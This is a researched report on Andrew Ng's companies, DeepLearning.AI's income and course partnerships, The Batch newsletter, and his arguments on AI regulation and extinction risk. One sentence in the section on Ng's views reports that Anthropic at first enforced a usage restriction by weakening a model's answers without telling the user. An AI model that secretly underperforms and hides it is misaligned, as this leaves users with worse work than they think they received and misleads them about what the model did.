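# DeepLearning.AI's business, Andrew Ng's affiliations and The Batch

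## What is The Batch, and why do its publisher's interests matter?

The Batch is a weekly email newsletter about artificial intelligence (AI) from DeepLearning.AI, a company that makes online courses. The computer scientist Andrew Ng founded and owns the company, and he opens the newsletter with a signed letter. Most of his letters are about building software, learning and careers. Some are about politics, and in those he argues that fears of an AI catastrophe are overblown and that many proposed AI laws would do more harm than good. He also founded, runs or helps to oversee several other companies that make money from AI. Readers therefore have reason to ask how much his business interests should affect the weight they give his writing.

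### The newsletter

The Batch probably began in 2019, though the month is uncertain. Issue 346 is dated 27 March 2026, and counting back a week at a time puts the first issue in August 2019. The online archive, *The Batch Newsletter*, held 361 posts in spring 2026, which would put the start a few months earlier. In an undated notice, *Sign up for Data Points*, DeepLearning.AI calls The Batch the AI newsletter with the most subscribers in the world, but the notice gives no figure.

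The Batch's format hardly changes from issue to issue. *Why there will be no AI jobpocalypse* (2026), the 8 May issue, opens with a letter from Ng, followed by a box headed "A message from DeepLearning.AI" that promotes a free course made with CopilotKit, a company that makes software for building AI agent interfaces. The news stories come next and cover ByteDance's video generator, Nvidia's chip design, a Gallup poll about AI at work and a robotics paper. The staff writers divide each story under fixed labels such as "What's new" and "Yes, but", and usually end with a line or two of unsigned opinion under "We're thinking". A single issue therefore mixes Ng's opinions, advertising for his company, reporting, and the editors' comments on that reporting.

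Politics takes up a modest share of the letters. Judging by their opening lines, three of the fifteen letters up to 27 March 2026 dealt with public policy or the fight over it, and another three announced a new course or tool. The editors sometimes take Ng's side outside the letters. In *Innovation Can't Win*, a Halloween-themed feature, they wrote that politicians and pundits had "conjured visions of doom" to get lawmakers to clamp down on AI.

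### Andrew Ng

Ng became known as a researcher at Stanford University, where he still teaches as an adjunct professor. In 2011 he helped start Google Brain, Google's research team for deep learning (training large neural networks, the method behind nearly all current AI). In 2012 he co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses from universities and companies. He joined the Chinese search company Baidu as chief scientist in May 2014 and left in spring 2017. That year he founded DeepLearning.AI and Landing AI, which makes software that interprets images. In 2018 he launched AI Fund, a venture studio that helps found companies and invests in them. Amazon appointed him to its board of directors in April 2024.

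A Coursera filing of April 2026 contradicts this sequence, dating Ng's time at Baidu from April 2017 to May 2024. This appears to be a mistake, since Ng announced in March 2017 that he was leaving Baidu and spent the following years running his own companies. Someone probably swapped the two dates and typed 2024 instead of 2014.

### What he argues

Ng's central claim about regulation is that governments should regulate applications of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. He made this case most fully for a US Senate forum on AI risk on 6 December 2023, where the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists him as managing general partner of AI Fund. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Ng wrote that a trained model counts as technology while it sits in a company's data center and no customer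 can use it. It becomes an application once engineers build it into software for a particular purpose, such as medical diagnosis. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a car. Regulators can work out what makes a blender safe, but they can't say much about what makes a motor safe without knowing what it will drive.

Ng therefore criticized a recent White House order for using the amount of computation that goes into training a model to judge how dangerous it is. He compared this to judging a motor's danger by its horsepower, since a small motor can power equipment in a bioweapons lab just as a large one can. He did support some AI regulation, and proposed stricter rules for riskier uses and for products that reach more people, so that a company with 100 million users would have heavier obligations than a startup with 100. He also asked Congress to make large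 platforms open their data to researchers and to fund government agencies to quantify AI risks.

The motor comparison works only to the extent that danger comes from the product and not from the model. A motor does nothing until someone builds it into something, but a model that can find security holes in other people's software is much closer to a finished tool. Ng partly conceded this in 2026. His *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* (2026), a letter from about the start of June, discussed Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic that was unusually good at finding such holes. Ng called the danger that attackers would exploit them before defenders could patch them "a legitimate risk". He also accepted, as a close call, a White House order that deals with the models themselves, under which the leading laboratories voluntarily share them with the government. He had already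 warned in the 2023 statement that a hostile state might use advanced AI to attack a regional bank with weaker defenses.

His second concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because their trained parameters are public. Ng usually calls them "open source". He defended them in August 2024, when California's legislature was about to send the governor SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. In Time's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), Ng argued that the bill would make developers liable for misuse they have no power to prevent. He thought its unclear requirements would force them to hire "armies of lawyers", a cost that would fall hardest on people who give their models away. He wrote that fewer open models would mean less competition, and also less safety because academic researchers need open models to find flaws. He cited measures against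 pornographic deepfakes and fake product reviews as examples of better lawmaking. According to Fortune (2024), the bill's other critics included large technology firms, venture capitalists, startups, open-source groups and the prominent researchers Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

The third claim is about other people's motives. In October 2023 SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted Ng as saying that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Two months later he repeated the charge to the Senate, writing that large companies hype fear to get licensing and reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He added that non-profits raise money by fighting dangers they have made up and that individuals earn speaking fees by spreading alarm, though he acknowledged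 that some people are sincerely worried. In his letter of 8 May 2026, he made a commercial version of the argument. Business software typically costs $100 to $1,000 per user per year, he wrote, but a company that persuades customers its AI can replace a $100,000 employee can charge $10,000 and look cheap.

In June 2026 he applied the charge to Anthropic, which had released a model called Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on its use. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), Ng accepted the restrictions on hacking and bioweapons as apparently well justified, but he objected to the one on using the model to build competing language models. Anthropic had at first enforced that restriction by weakening the model's answers without telling the user. Ng saw this as a company using safety arguments to hinder competitors.

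Behind all three claims is his view that AI is very unlikely to wipe out humanity. For the Senate he worked through an example covering the next hundred years. He put the chance that a leading AI system "goes rogue" and adopts a goal that involves killing everyone at less than 1 in 1,000. He put the chance that other AI systems fail to notice and stop it at less than 1 in 100, and the chance that it then gains the means to do it at less than 1 in 100. Multiplied together:

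1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

Ng called the calculation hypothetical and said some of its assumptions were debatable, but people who repeat the number often leave this out. The result also depends heavily on the three guesses. If each is too low by a factor of ten, the answer becomes 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, and an AI system that can complete the first step might well be better than average at the second. The figure also covers just one route to extinction. Ng did say he believed the risk of this scenario to be "vanishingly small", so the number is a fair guide to his opinion, even if it isn't a reliable measure of the risk.

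Since SB 1047, the argument has moved partly to who should make the rules. In July 2025 Ng wrote in The Batch that he was disappointed when Congress left a proposed moratorium on state AI laws out of a budget bill. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (27 March 2026), he backed a White House proposal for federal preemption, under which federal rules would override state laws that limit AI development. States would keep control over zoning, general consumer protection and their own use of AI. Ng argued that a single badly designed state law could hold back AI across the country.

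Ng still dismisses warnings that AI could cause human extinction. In *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, Constantin (2026) reported that he told Bloomberg TV on 17 September 2026 that such warnings were "much more science fiction than science" and that the industry was once again stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. An Anthropic researcher had resigned nine days earlier, accusing the company of gambling with people's lives, and the resignation post had drawn 150 million views. Ng saw the warnings that followed as a campaign, but Constantin wrote that her outlet's reporting had found imitation rather than coordination.

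### Interests, disclosure and bias

Ng regularly asks his readers to consider what other people stand to gain. In the March 2026 letter, he said that when he hears an argument against AI, he considers its merits and also whether the people making it are consistent or are just using whatever will sway the public. It is reasonable to ask him similar questions.

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a person's private interest could influence a judgment that others rely on, whether or not it does. Suppose a surveyor who owns a share of a roofing company inspects a house for a buyer and reports that it needs a new roof. Her share certificate proves she has an interest, and the buyer can check whether she told him about it. It is much harder to know whether the interest influenced her report, because that depends on what she would have reported without the share, and she may not know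 that herself. Telling the buyer about the share gives him reason to be cautious, but it doesn't make her judgment any sounder. Failing to tell him would be wrong even if her report were accurate.

Ng's business roles are mostly easy to find, and he is often identified by them. The note at the end of his 2024 article in Time lists DeepLearning.AI, AI Fund, Landing AI and Coursera. It omits Amazon, whose board he had joined four months earlier. The omission makes the disclosure incomplete, but it is not evidence of why he opposed the bill.

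A speaker's interests matter because testimony is informative only to the extent that the speaker would say something different if the facts were different. Suppose half of all old roofs need replacing, and a surveyor with no stake recommends a new roof for 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the sound ones. Her recommendation raises the chance that a roof is bad from 50% to 90%. A surveyor with a stake might recommend a new roof for 95% of the bad ones and 50% of the sound ones, in which case her recommendation raises the chance only to about 66%. Her recommendation is weaker evidence that the roof is bad, but it is not evidence that the roof is sound.

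Readers can check an argument without trusting the person who makes it. Ng's point that a developer can't control what strangers do with a model they have downloaded is right or wrong regardless of what he owns. In practice, though, his arguments are mixed with judgments that readers have to take on trust. Anyone can verify the multiplication in his extinction estimate, but the three numbers he multiplies are his own judgments.

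A writer with a stake in a subject can also mislead readers without printing anything false, by leaving out whatever doesn't suit him. In his letter in the 8 May 2026 issue, Ng told readers that there would be no collapse in employment, and he cited strong hiring of software engineers. Later in the issue, the staff's story about a Gallup poll reported that Stanford economists had found employment falling in jobs exposed to AI, with software developers among their examples. The Batch did print evidence that didn't suit Ng's argument, but anyone who read only his letter would have missed it.

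## How does DeepLearning.AI make money, and what do its partners get?

DeepLearning.AI sells courses through Coursera and through a membership on its own website. It also sells conference tickets and takes sponsors. It makes many of its free courses with AI companies, and Ng says none of those companies has ever paid for one. Only its income from Coursera is public, because Ng chairs Coursera's board and US listed companies must disclose their larger deals with their directors.

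### Ownership and income

According to Coursera's *Form 10-K/A*, a 30 April 2026 amendment to its annual report, Ng is the sole owner of DeepLearning LLC, which owns all of DeepLearning.AI Corp., the company that makes the courses. DeepLearning.AI does not disclose its total revenue.

The membership is called DeepLearning.AI Pro. Ng wrote in *Introducing DeepLearning.AI Pro* that it covered more than 150 programs. Members pay monthly or yearly, and *DeepLearning.AI Membership* offers 20% off annual plans. The help page *How much does the DeepLearning.AI Pro membership cost?* gives no dollar price and refers buyers to the membership page. Businesses can buy a team plan for 10 to 100 users at $25 per user per month, billed annually, according to *Give your team AI skills you can trust*. That comes to between $3,000 and $30,000 a year, depending on team size. Larger customers must request a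 quote.

The company also runs AI Dev, a conference for software developers. Tickets for the New York event in November 2025 cost $399 to $799, according to *AI Dev 25 x NYC* (2025), and the company told potential sponsors in its *Sponsors Interest Form* that more than 1,200 people came. If they had all bought full tickets, sales would have been between $480,000 and $960,000 before costs. For the next New York event, on 30 November and 1 December 2026, a standard pass cost $599 and a pass with a year of Pro membership cost $799. The $200 difference gives a rough idea of what a year of Pro is worth, though the company may have discounted the bundle.

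Sponsors pay for a presence at these conferences. For example, the listing for *AI Dev 26 x SF*, the April 2026 conference in San Francisco, invited partners to host a demo table. DeepLearning.AI doesn't appear to publish what sponsors pay.

The Batch seems to earn money indirectly, by bringing readers to DeepLearning.AI's website, where some presumably become paying members. The promotional box below Ng's letter usually advertises one of DeepLearning.AI's own offerings, such as the free voice-programming challenge in The Batch's *A New Generation Studies AI, Apple's Recipe for On-Device Models* (2026).

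Coursera is DeepLearning.AI's only source of income with published figures, but it may not be the largest. It paid DeepLearning.AI about $8.7 million in 2025. DeepLearning.AI would need 29,000 users paying the team price of $300 per year to match that, or about 0.4% of the 7 million learners it advertises. It may have far fewer paying users than that or far more.

### The agreement with Coursera

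Under Coursera's *Online Course Hosting & Platform Services Agreement* (2020), which took effect on 1 October 2020, DeepLearning.AI gets half of the net revenue from each learner who pays for one of its courses. Half of that share is a license fee for the course material. The other half pays for services DeepLearning.AI must provide: answering some learners' posts, watching the discussion forums for problems, and marketing both its own courses and Coursera's platform as a whole.

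The contract lists promotion in DeepLearning.AI's "emails or other newsletters" as one way to do this marketing. It doesn't mention The Batch, and it lets DeepLearning.AI choose the methods. Still, when The Batch promotes a course on Coursera, DeepLearning.AI is doing work that Coursera pays for.

"Net" revenue is what remains after refunds, taxes, the cost of online advertising, app-store fees and any unusual computing costs. Suppose a learner pays $50 and Coursera deducts $6. Of the remaining $44, DeepLearning.AI gets $22 ($11 for the material and $11 for the services) and Coursera keeps $22.

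Different terms apply to the Machine Learning Specialization, a set of courses that DeepLearning.AI developed with Stanford. Coursera pays Stanford 60% of the net revenue, which would be $26.40 on the same $44, and Stanford passes on DeepLearning.AI's share. Coursera has no role in how the two divide the money.

Either company can end the main agreement with 90 days' notice, and the agreement is not exclusive. DeepLearning.AI can therefore sell the same courses to its own members, and its membership includes the Machine Learning Specialization. But it may not use learners' email addresses it gets from Coursera to promote open online courses on a competing platform.

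A deal like this needs outside review because Ng has an interest on both sides. He owns about 4% of Coursera and all of DeepLearning.AI, so each extra dollar Coursera pays DeepLearning.AI gains him much more than it costs him as a Coursera shareholder. Coursera's policy requires its audit committee of independent directors to review such transactions and consider, among other things, whether the terms are at least as good for Coursera as it could get from an unrelated company. Coursera has since made a second large deal with a company of Ng's, investing $100 million in his tutoring startup LearnVector (Dina, 2026, *Coursera backs Andrew Ng's new AI startup with $100m*).

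In *Coursera 10-K Highlights*, Dhawal Shah, chief executive of the course-review site Class Central, thought DeepLearning.AI probably got a higher share of revenue than other course makers, because its courses were not part of Coursera Plus, a subscription to most of the catalog. He also calculated that payments for content came to only 34% of Coursera's consumer revenue in 2021.

Comparing that 34% with DeepLearning.AI's 50% would be misleading. Coursera's consumer revenue included subscription sales on which it owed course makers nothing, which lowered the average. Half of DeepLearning.AI's share also pays for marketing and support, which other partners might not provide. A fair comparison would require other large partners' contracts, which are not public.

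### How much Coursera pays

Shah compiled the payment figures for 2019 to 2024 from Coursera's annual reports and published them in Class Central's *DeepLearning.AI to Cross $100M in Sales on Coursera* and an earlier article. The table combines them with the 2025 figure from Coursera's April 2026 filing.

| Year | Paid to DeepLearning.AI ($ million) | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5.9 | |
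| 2020 | 6.2 | +5% |
| 2021 | 6.6 | +6% |
| 2022 | 5.7 | −13% |
| 2023 | 7.4 | +30% |
| 2024 | 8.6 | +16% |
| 2025 | 8.7 | +1% |

Small differences between years may not mean much. The figures up to 2021 are for fees DeepLearning.AI earned during the year, while the 2025 figure is for payments Coursera made, and Coursera might not pay a fee earned in December until the next year. Shah also noticed that the earliest figures differ from those in the prospectus for Coursera's stock market listing. Even so, growth clearly slowed in 2025. Learners may have moved to DeepLearning.AI's own membership, or demand on Coursera may have leveled off.

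If all of the $8.7 million in payments came under the 50% rule and Coursera deducted nothing, learners paid about $17.4 million for the courses. That is 2.3% of Coursera's 2025 revenue of $757.5 million.

The real share is probably higher. Coursera makes deductions, so learners must have paid more than $17.4 million. The calculation also leaves out the courses made with Stanford, because Coursera sends that money to Stanford first, so DeepLearning.AI's total income from courses on Coursera is probably more than $8.7 million.

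Shah used the same doubling method to predict that cumulative sales would reach $100 million in 2025. Based on the table, they reached about $98 million. But the table starts in 2019, and Coursera had been selling the courses since 2017, so the true total has very likely passed $100 million.

DeepLearning.AI matters much more to Ng than to Coursera. It accounts for 2% or 3% of Coursera's revenue, which makes it a useful partner but hardly an essential one, while nearly $9 million a year is a substantial sum for a company with one owner.

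### How short courses are made

A short course lasts an hour or two and usually teaches learners to build something with a particular company's tool. DeepLearning.AI designs the lessons and is responsible for their quality, while engineers from the partner company supply the technical knowledge and often teach the course. Its partners include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, along with smaller companies such as LangChain and Weights & Biases.

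In a letter of 3 July 2026, which opened the issue of The Batch titled *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, Ng explained how the company chooses its partners. He wrote that its motto is "Learners first, Partners second, Ourselves last." His team first decides which topics matter most to AI engineers, then looks for partners who are experts in them. He compared a partner's product to the car in a driving lesson, since learners need some car to practice in but can use the skill in any car afterward.

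Ng also wrote that "we have never accepted payment from any partner to create a course." He disclosed his seat on Amazon's board and said the company always tries to disclose any additional relationship with a partner.

He had made the same claim two years earlier in *The World Needs High-Quality AI Education More Than Ever*, a letter in The Batch from about July 2024. He wrote that quite a few companies had offered to pay and that he had always refused. He added that DeepLearning.AI had withdrawn some profitable paid content because it wasn't good enough, but he didn't say what the content was or how much revenue it had brought in.

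In the newsletter version of the 2026 letter, Ng wrote that companies "sometimes offer payment". The separate copy, *How We Decide What Courses to Teach*, omits this and mentions only that people suggest topics and partners. He had already described such offers in public, so the omission doesn't look like concealment. Only his own word supports his claim never to have taken payment, but the claim is specific, and any partner that had paid could contradict it.

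### Are the courses product showcases?

*A Candid Review of DeepLearning.ai's Short Courses*, a post on the programmers' discussion site Hacker News, argued the opposite. The writer praised Ng's earlier teaching but complained that most of the short courses work "more as product showcases than educational resources". The four examples included a course on searching documents that was really a tour of LlamaIndex and another that was a tutorial for Amazon Bedrock. The writer acknowledged that the courses are free, but thought they seemed designed to steer developers toward particular commercial products.

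This is one person's opinion, and four examples from a catalog of more than 150 courses can't show what "most" of them are like. But readers can easily test the complaint on individual courses by asking what a learner could still use if she never touched the partner's product again.

The course that best supports the critic is *Voice for AI Agents and Applications*, from June 2026, which was made with the startup Vocal Bridge and is taught by its chief executive. But Ng's introduction does explain a general problem. A program can convert speech to text, work out an answer and convert it back to speech, which is reliable but slow. Models that go directly from voice to voice are faster but harder to control. Vocal Bridge combines a fast agent that keeps the conversation going with a slower one that reasons in the background. A learner could apply that idea with other tools.

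In the exercises, however, learners practice using Vocal Bridge more than they practice building a voice system, because the company's code handles most of the difficult work. In the lesson *Overview of Voice UI*, the instructor presents the rest of the course as three ways to connect Vocal Bridge to other software. Learners add a Vocal Bridge component to an app, use the company's code to give an existing agent a voice "in just two lines of code", and place phone calls with a Vocal Bridge command. According to the outline of *Voice for AI Agents and Applications*, they then score the calls with Vocal Bridge's evaluation tool and hear from one of the company's board members.

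Ng's car comparison is weaker here than it sounds. People can switch cars easily because every car has its pedals in the same places, but software commands differ in name and behavior from one company to another. He might reply that switching takes little work now that coding agents write most of the code. In *Building Voice-Enabled Apps Is Easier Than You May Think*, he described adding voice to an app in less than an hour with Anthropic's Claude Code. If that is typical, moving the app to a competitor's product might not take much longer.

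Other courses are easier to defend. DeepLearning.AI advertised *Vibe Coding 101 with Replit* in *Compact Vision-Language with Open Weights, Faster Learning, Diffusion in Few Steps*, an issue of The Batch. The course has the product's name in its title, so learners know which product they will use. They host their apps on Replit, but planning, prompting and debugging with a coding agent are much the same on other platforms. Ng's *Agentic AI*, part of the paid membership, uses plain Python and doesn't depend on a partner's framework.

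DeepLearning.AI can also partner with more than one company on the same subject. It released *Building AI Voice Agents for Production* (2025) with LiveKit and RealAvatar 13 months before the Vocal Bridge course. Someone who takes both will see more than one approach, though many people will take only the newer one.

The critic's description is therefore roughly accurate for the Vocal Bridge exercises, but not for the whole catalog. The hosting agreement lets Coursera remove "inappropriate advertising content" that has no direct teaching purpose, while DeepLearning.AI decides for itself what is appropriate on its own website.

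### What "no payment" leaves open

Ng's statement covers payment "to create a course". Partners can help DeepLearning.AI in other ways, most of which he doesn't discuss in the letter.

Staff time is the most obvious contribution partners make. If an engineer who costs her employer $300,000 a year spends a month preparing and recording a course, the partner has contributed $25,000 of work. This is normal in joint projects between companies, and it is hard to see how else DeepLearning.AI could get the people who built a tool to teach it. But companies that can spare an engineer for a month have a better chance of becoming partners.

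Learners do their exercises in the browser, and someone has to pay when those exercises call a commercial AI model. Ng also doesn't say in the letter whether partners provide free credits for this.

Partners get publicity in return. The startup Vocal Bridge advertised the course next to Ng's name on its home page, *Give voice to your agents and apps*. Ng had also invited readers of his letter on voice apps to try the product for free. Having one of the field's best-known teachers introduce it to several million developers could easily be worth more to a young company than the course cost to make.

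Some course partners also support the conferences. CopilotKit, whose free course The Batch promoted in May 2026, and Vocal Bridge were both listed among the sponsors and partners of the New York conference that autumn. Ng's statement would still be true if a company made a course without payment but paid to sponsor a conference, so it does not rule out money passing between DeepLearning.AI and its course partners. There is no evidence that sponsors get courses in return.

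The partners' names also help DeepLearning.AI sell subscriptions. It tells business customers that its courses are "co-created with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google" and others. The material that partners help make for free is part of a product that costs $300 per user per year. A partner could also buy the team plan for its own staff without breaking the promise about payment.

Vocal Bridge raises a more serious problem, because Ng has a stake in its success. AI Fund, Ng's venture studio, lists the startup as a portfolio company in *Vocal Bridge*. Ng disclosed the tie in *New course*, his announcement of the course on X, which called Vocal Bridge "an AI Fund portfolio company". But DeepLearning.AI's 3 July newsletter advertised a free voice course with the same three exercises, and the text of the ad mentioned neither Vocal Bridge nor AI Fund. The ad appeared directly below the letter in which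 Ng promised to try to disclose such ties.

The promise not to take payment offers little protection when Ng's own fund owns part of a partner. Suppose AI Fund owned 20% of a startup worth $10 million, and a popular course raised the startup's value by 10%. The fund's stake would gain $200,000, even though the startup had paid DeepLearning.AI nothing.

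## What does Ng own or oversee outside DeepLearning.AI?

Ng has roles at six other companies. Coursera and Amazon are publicly traded, so they must disclose his shares and pay. The other four are private and don't have to. His Coursera shares, worth about $53 million at the end of 2025, are his largest holding with a published value, though his stake in LearnVector, a new tutoring company, may be worth more. Most of the titles and dates below come from Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026).

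| Company | Ng's role | Ownership and pay |
|---|---|---|
| Coursera | Chairman since 2014 | 7,243,326 shares in March 2026; $242,938 in director pay for 2025 |
| LearnVector | Founder and chief executive | Not disclosed |
| AI Fund | Managing general partner since January 2018 | Not disclosed |
| Landing AI | Executive chairman since August 2024 | Not disclosed |
| AI Aspire | Managing partner since July 2025 | Not disclosed |
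| Amazon | Director since April 2024 | 1,984 shares and 3,968 still to vest; no new award in 2025 |

The list may not be complete, because Coursera also describes Ng as a board member of "several privately-held companies engaged in AI" without naming them.

### Coursera

Coursera sells courses, subscriptions and degrees. Individual learners accounted for $502.2 million of its $757.5 million revenue in 2025, and organizations accounted for the rest. Ng and his co-founder ran the company together from January 2012 to April 2014.

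Ng's 7,243,326 shares made up 4.3% of Coursera on 31 March 2026. At $7.36 each, the closing price on the last day of 2025, they were worth $53.3 million. In May 2026 Coursera merged with Udemy, another course platform, and paid Udemy's shareholders in new Coursera shares. When the companies announced the deal, they expected Coursera's existing shareholders to own about 59% of the combined business. If Ng has kept all his shares, he now owns about 2.5% of it.

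Coursera paid Ng $57,500 in cash and $185,438 in stock for serving as a director in 2025. He also has a consulting agreement from 2014 that pays him $1 a year plus expenses. A 1% rise in Coursera's share price would increase the value of his shares by about $533,000, more than twice his director's pay for 2025.

Coursera's board considers seven of its nine directors independent. The exceptions are Ng and the chief executive, Greg Hart. The board gives no separate reason for Ng, but his ownership of DeepLearning.AI is probably enough to disqualify him. Under New York Stock Exchange rules, a director isn't independent if he works for a company that receives more than $1 million a year from the listed company, or more than 2% of its own revenue if that is higher. Coursera paid DeepLearning.AI $8.7 million in 2025 under their hosting agreement. DeepLearning.AI would need revenue of at least $435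 million for that payment to fall within the limit.

Laws on the largest AI models would affect Coursera only indirectly, by changing the price or quality of the models it builds into its products. Government money for retraining workers would matter more, as would anything that changed how many people want to learn about AI.

### LearnVector

LearnVector is building AI agents as personal tutors for working adults. Coursera says the tutors will adapt to each learner, practice with them until they master the material, and help them demonstrate what they have learned. LearnVector plans to release its first products in early 2027.

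In July 2026 Coursera agreed to invest $100 million in LearnVector. According to Axios' *Coursera investing $100 million in Andrew Ng's new startup*, this bought roughly a third of the company. That valued LearnVector at about $300 million including Coursera's cash, or $200 million without it, which is high for a new company with nothing on sale. The investment was also large for Coursera, whose free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment in the business) was $78.5 million in 2025.

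Ng was on both sides of the deal. If the third of LearnVector that Coursera bought was worth only $80 million, Coursera's shareholders lost $20 million and LearnVector's other owners gained that amount. Ng's 2.5% share of the loss would be $500,000. His share of the gain depends on how much of LearnVector he owns, and would be $10 million if he owns half of the remaining two-thirds.

Hart told Axios that Coursera had followed the required process for a deal with one of its own directors and had used a special committee of its board. Such a committee is meant to let directors with no stake in a deal decide whether to make it and at what price. Hart argued that Coursera could invest at the very start of a company founded by one of the world's leading AI experts. That argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't check the price without seeing what the committee saw.

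A second problem is that Ng chairs one education company, Coursera, and has started another, LearnVector. Directors generally may not take for themselves a business opportunity that belongs to the company they serve, and Coursera's code of conduct covers the subject. Coursera owns a third of LearnVector, so it will share in the profits if Ng's idea works, but two-thirds of them will go to others, including Ng.

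The two companies will also have to keep negotiating, because they are exploring ways to combine LearnVector's technology with Coursera's courses and what it has learned from more than 300 million learners. Any contract between them worth more than $120,000 should go to Coursera's audit committee under its policy on related-party transactions.

Privacy law and rules on AI in education could affect LearnVector directly. For example, the European Union's AI Act treats software that evaluates learning outcomes in education and vocational training as high-risk. LearnVector's tutor may fall into that category, depending on how it tests people and who relies on the results. Laws that protect schoolchildren should matter less, because the company is aiming at adults.

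### AI Fund, Landing AI and AI Aspire

AI Fund is a venture studio, so it gets involved earlier than an ordinary venture capital firm, which buys shares in companies that already exist. A studio may choose the idea, recruit the founder, lend engineers and provide the first funding, and it usually gets a larger share of the company in return.

AI Fund raised $175 million for its first fund in 2018 from investors including New Enterprise Associates (NEA), Sequoia, Greylock and SoftBank. It raised another $190 million in 2025. Managers of such funds typically earn a yearly fee of about 2% of the money raised, plus about 20% of any profit. On those terms, a $190 million fund would pay its managers $3.8 million a year in fees, and another $38 million if its investments doubled in value. AI Fund's actual terms and Ng's share of the fees and profit are private.

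The managers earn most of that profit share when a portfolio company is sold or goes public. In autumn 2026, news outlets reported that the education company Pearson was buying Workera, an AI Fund portfolio company that tests employees' skills. The portfolio also includes the voice startup Vocal Bridge.

NEA's investment is another link to Coursera, because NEA's funds own 7.6% of Coursera and two of its partners sit on Coursera's board as independent directors. This doesn't show that either partner favors Ng, and as large shareholders they would lose money on a bad deal. But the link makes it worth knowing who is on the LearnVector committee, and Axios did not name the members.

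Most of AI Fund's companies build products on models that other companies have trained. They benefit when good models are cheap and freely available, so a law that discouraged developers from releasing open-weight models could raise these companies' costs. Laws on particular uses of AI would affect individual startups. A company that screens job applicants, for instance, could be hurt more by an employment law than by a limit on the computing power used in training.

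Landing AI's LandingLens product lets manufacturers train a system to spot defects in photographs of their goods, and its document extraction tool turns forms, tables and scanned pages into data that other programs can use. Ng was chief executive and chairman from October 2017 to August 2024, when he became executive chairman, a role that normally still involves helping to run the company. Privacy law matters to the document business because customers may upload medical or financial records, while industrial safety rules matter more to the inspection business.

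Ng has led AI Aspire since it was formed in July 2025. The firm advises companies on AI strategy, so it benefits when businesses want to adopt AI but aren't sure how.

### The seat on Amazon's board

Amazon pays its directors only in stock and usually makes an award once every three years. Ng received no award in 2025. The 1,984 shares he owned in February 2026 are exactly half of the 3,968 still to vest, which suggests a single award of 5,952 shares released in three equal parts. Amazon valued its shares at about $233 each when it made awards to other directors in September 2025. At that price, Ng's whole award would be worth about $1.4 million. A 1% rise in Amazon's share price would gain him about $14,000, compared with $533,000 for the same rise at Coursera.

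Amazon's board classes Ng as an independent director. Before deciding, it considered payments Amazon had made in the past year to DeepLearning.AI or its affiliates. It said they were made in the ordinary course of business and "were not significant" for either company. Ng is not classed as independent at Coursera, but the results can differ because independence depends on a director's relationship with each company.

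Amazon did not disclose the amount or purpose of these payments. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director loses his independent status if a company he controls receives more than $200,000 a year from the listed company, or more than 5% of the recipient's revenue if that is higher. DeepLearning.AI received $8.7 million from Coursera alone, so by a rough estimate Amazon could have paid it at least $435,000 in 2025 without affecting Ng's status. The actual payments may have been much smaller.

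The payments don't disprove Ng's statement that no partner has ever paid DeepLearning.AI to create a course, because Amazon may have paid for something else. But Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, is a course partner, so the disclosure shows that at least one partner has paid DeepLearning.AI or a related company. Ng did not mention this when he explained how he chooses partners.

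### What an Amazon director can decide

Ng has one of eleven votes on Amazon's board, which oversees management and plans for the succession of the chief executive. The board held six meetings in 2025 and had conference calls in most months. Ng can question executives, see internal reports and try to persuade the other directors, but he can't give orders to staff, set the price of a cloud service or decide on his own to release a model.

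Ng sits on the Amazon board's nominating and corporate governance committee, which recommends new directors and oversees the risks of the company's AI development. In the year before the 2026 meeting, the committee reviewed Amazon's approach to responsible AI. The audit committee, which Ng is not on, oversees lobbying and political contributions, though he could still discuss them at full board meetings.

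As an Amazon director, Ng must act in the interests of the company and its shareholders when he makes decisions for it. He must also keep confidential what he learns in the boardroom, which limits what he can tell his readers. These duties don't oblige him to argue for Amazon's interests in The Batch.

### The 2026 campaign against four directors

On 20 April 2026 five investor and advocacy groups, including SOC Investment Group and Oxfam America, asked Amazon's shareholders to vote against Ng and three other directors. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Investors Call For Director Removals Over Proposals* (2026), the groups complained that the four had kept shareholder proposals off the ballot and failed to engage with the people who filed them. All four were current or former members of the governance committee.

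Amazon had left out at least seven shareholder proposals, according to Manifest's *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*. They concerned AI, diversity programs, lobbying, plastics and human rights, and came from both supporters and opponents of corporate social and environmental activism. Companies usually ask the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whether it objects before they exclude a proposal. The SEC said it would not object in these cases, but it relied entirely on the view of Amazon's lawyers, so its reply was not a finding that Amazon was right.

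One of the excluded proposals fell within the work of Ng's committee. Its text appears in PRI's *Report on the alignment of sale and deployment of artificial intelligence*, an entry in a database kept by an international network of investors. The proposers asked the board to report on whether Amazon's sales of AI and cloud services were consistent with its own principles for responsible AI. They cited a cloud contract with Israel, systems that US authorities use to track immigrants, and facial recognition in Ring doorbell cameras. In another proposal, recorded in PRI's *Report on how U.S. immigration policy and enforcement impacts Amazon*, the proposers asked how immigration policy affected the company's operations.

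The case against Ng was weaker than the one against the others. The groups wanted new people on the committee and complained that its members over the past year had been the three longest-serving independent directors. PRI's *Amazon Vote No on Directors (Jonathan Rubinstein)* (2026) names them as Patricia Stonesifer, Jonathan Rubinstein and Jamie Gorelick. Ng was not among the three and had been on the board for only two years, so he had probably joined the committee recently and may have had little or no part in the decision to exclude the proposals.

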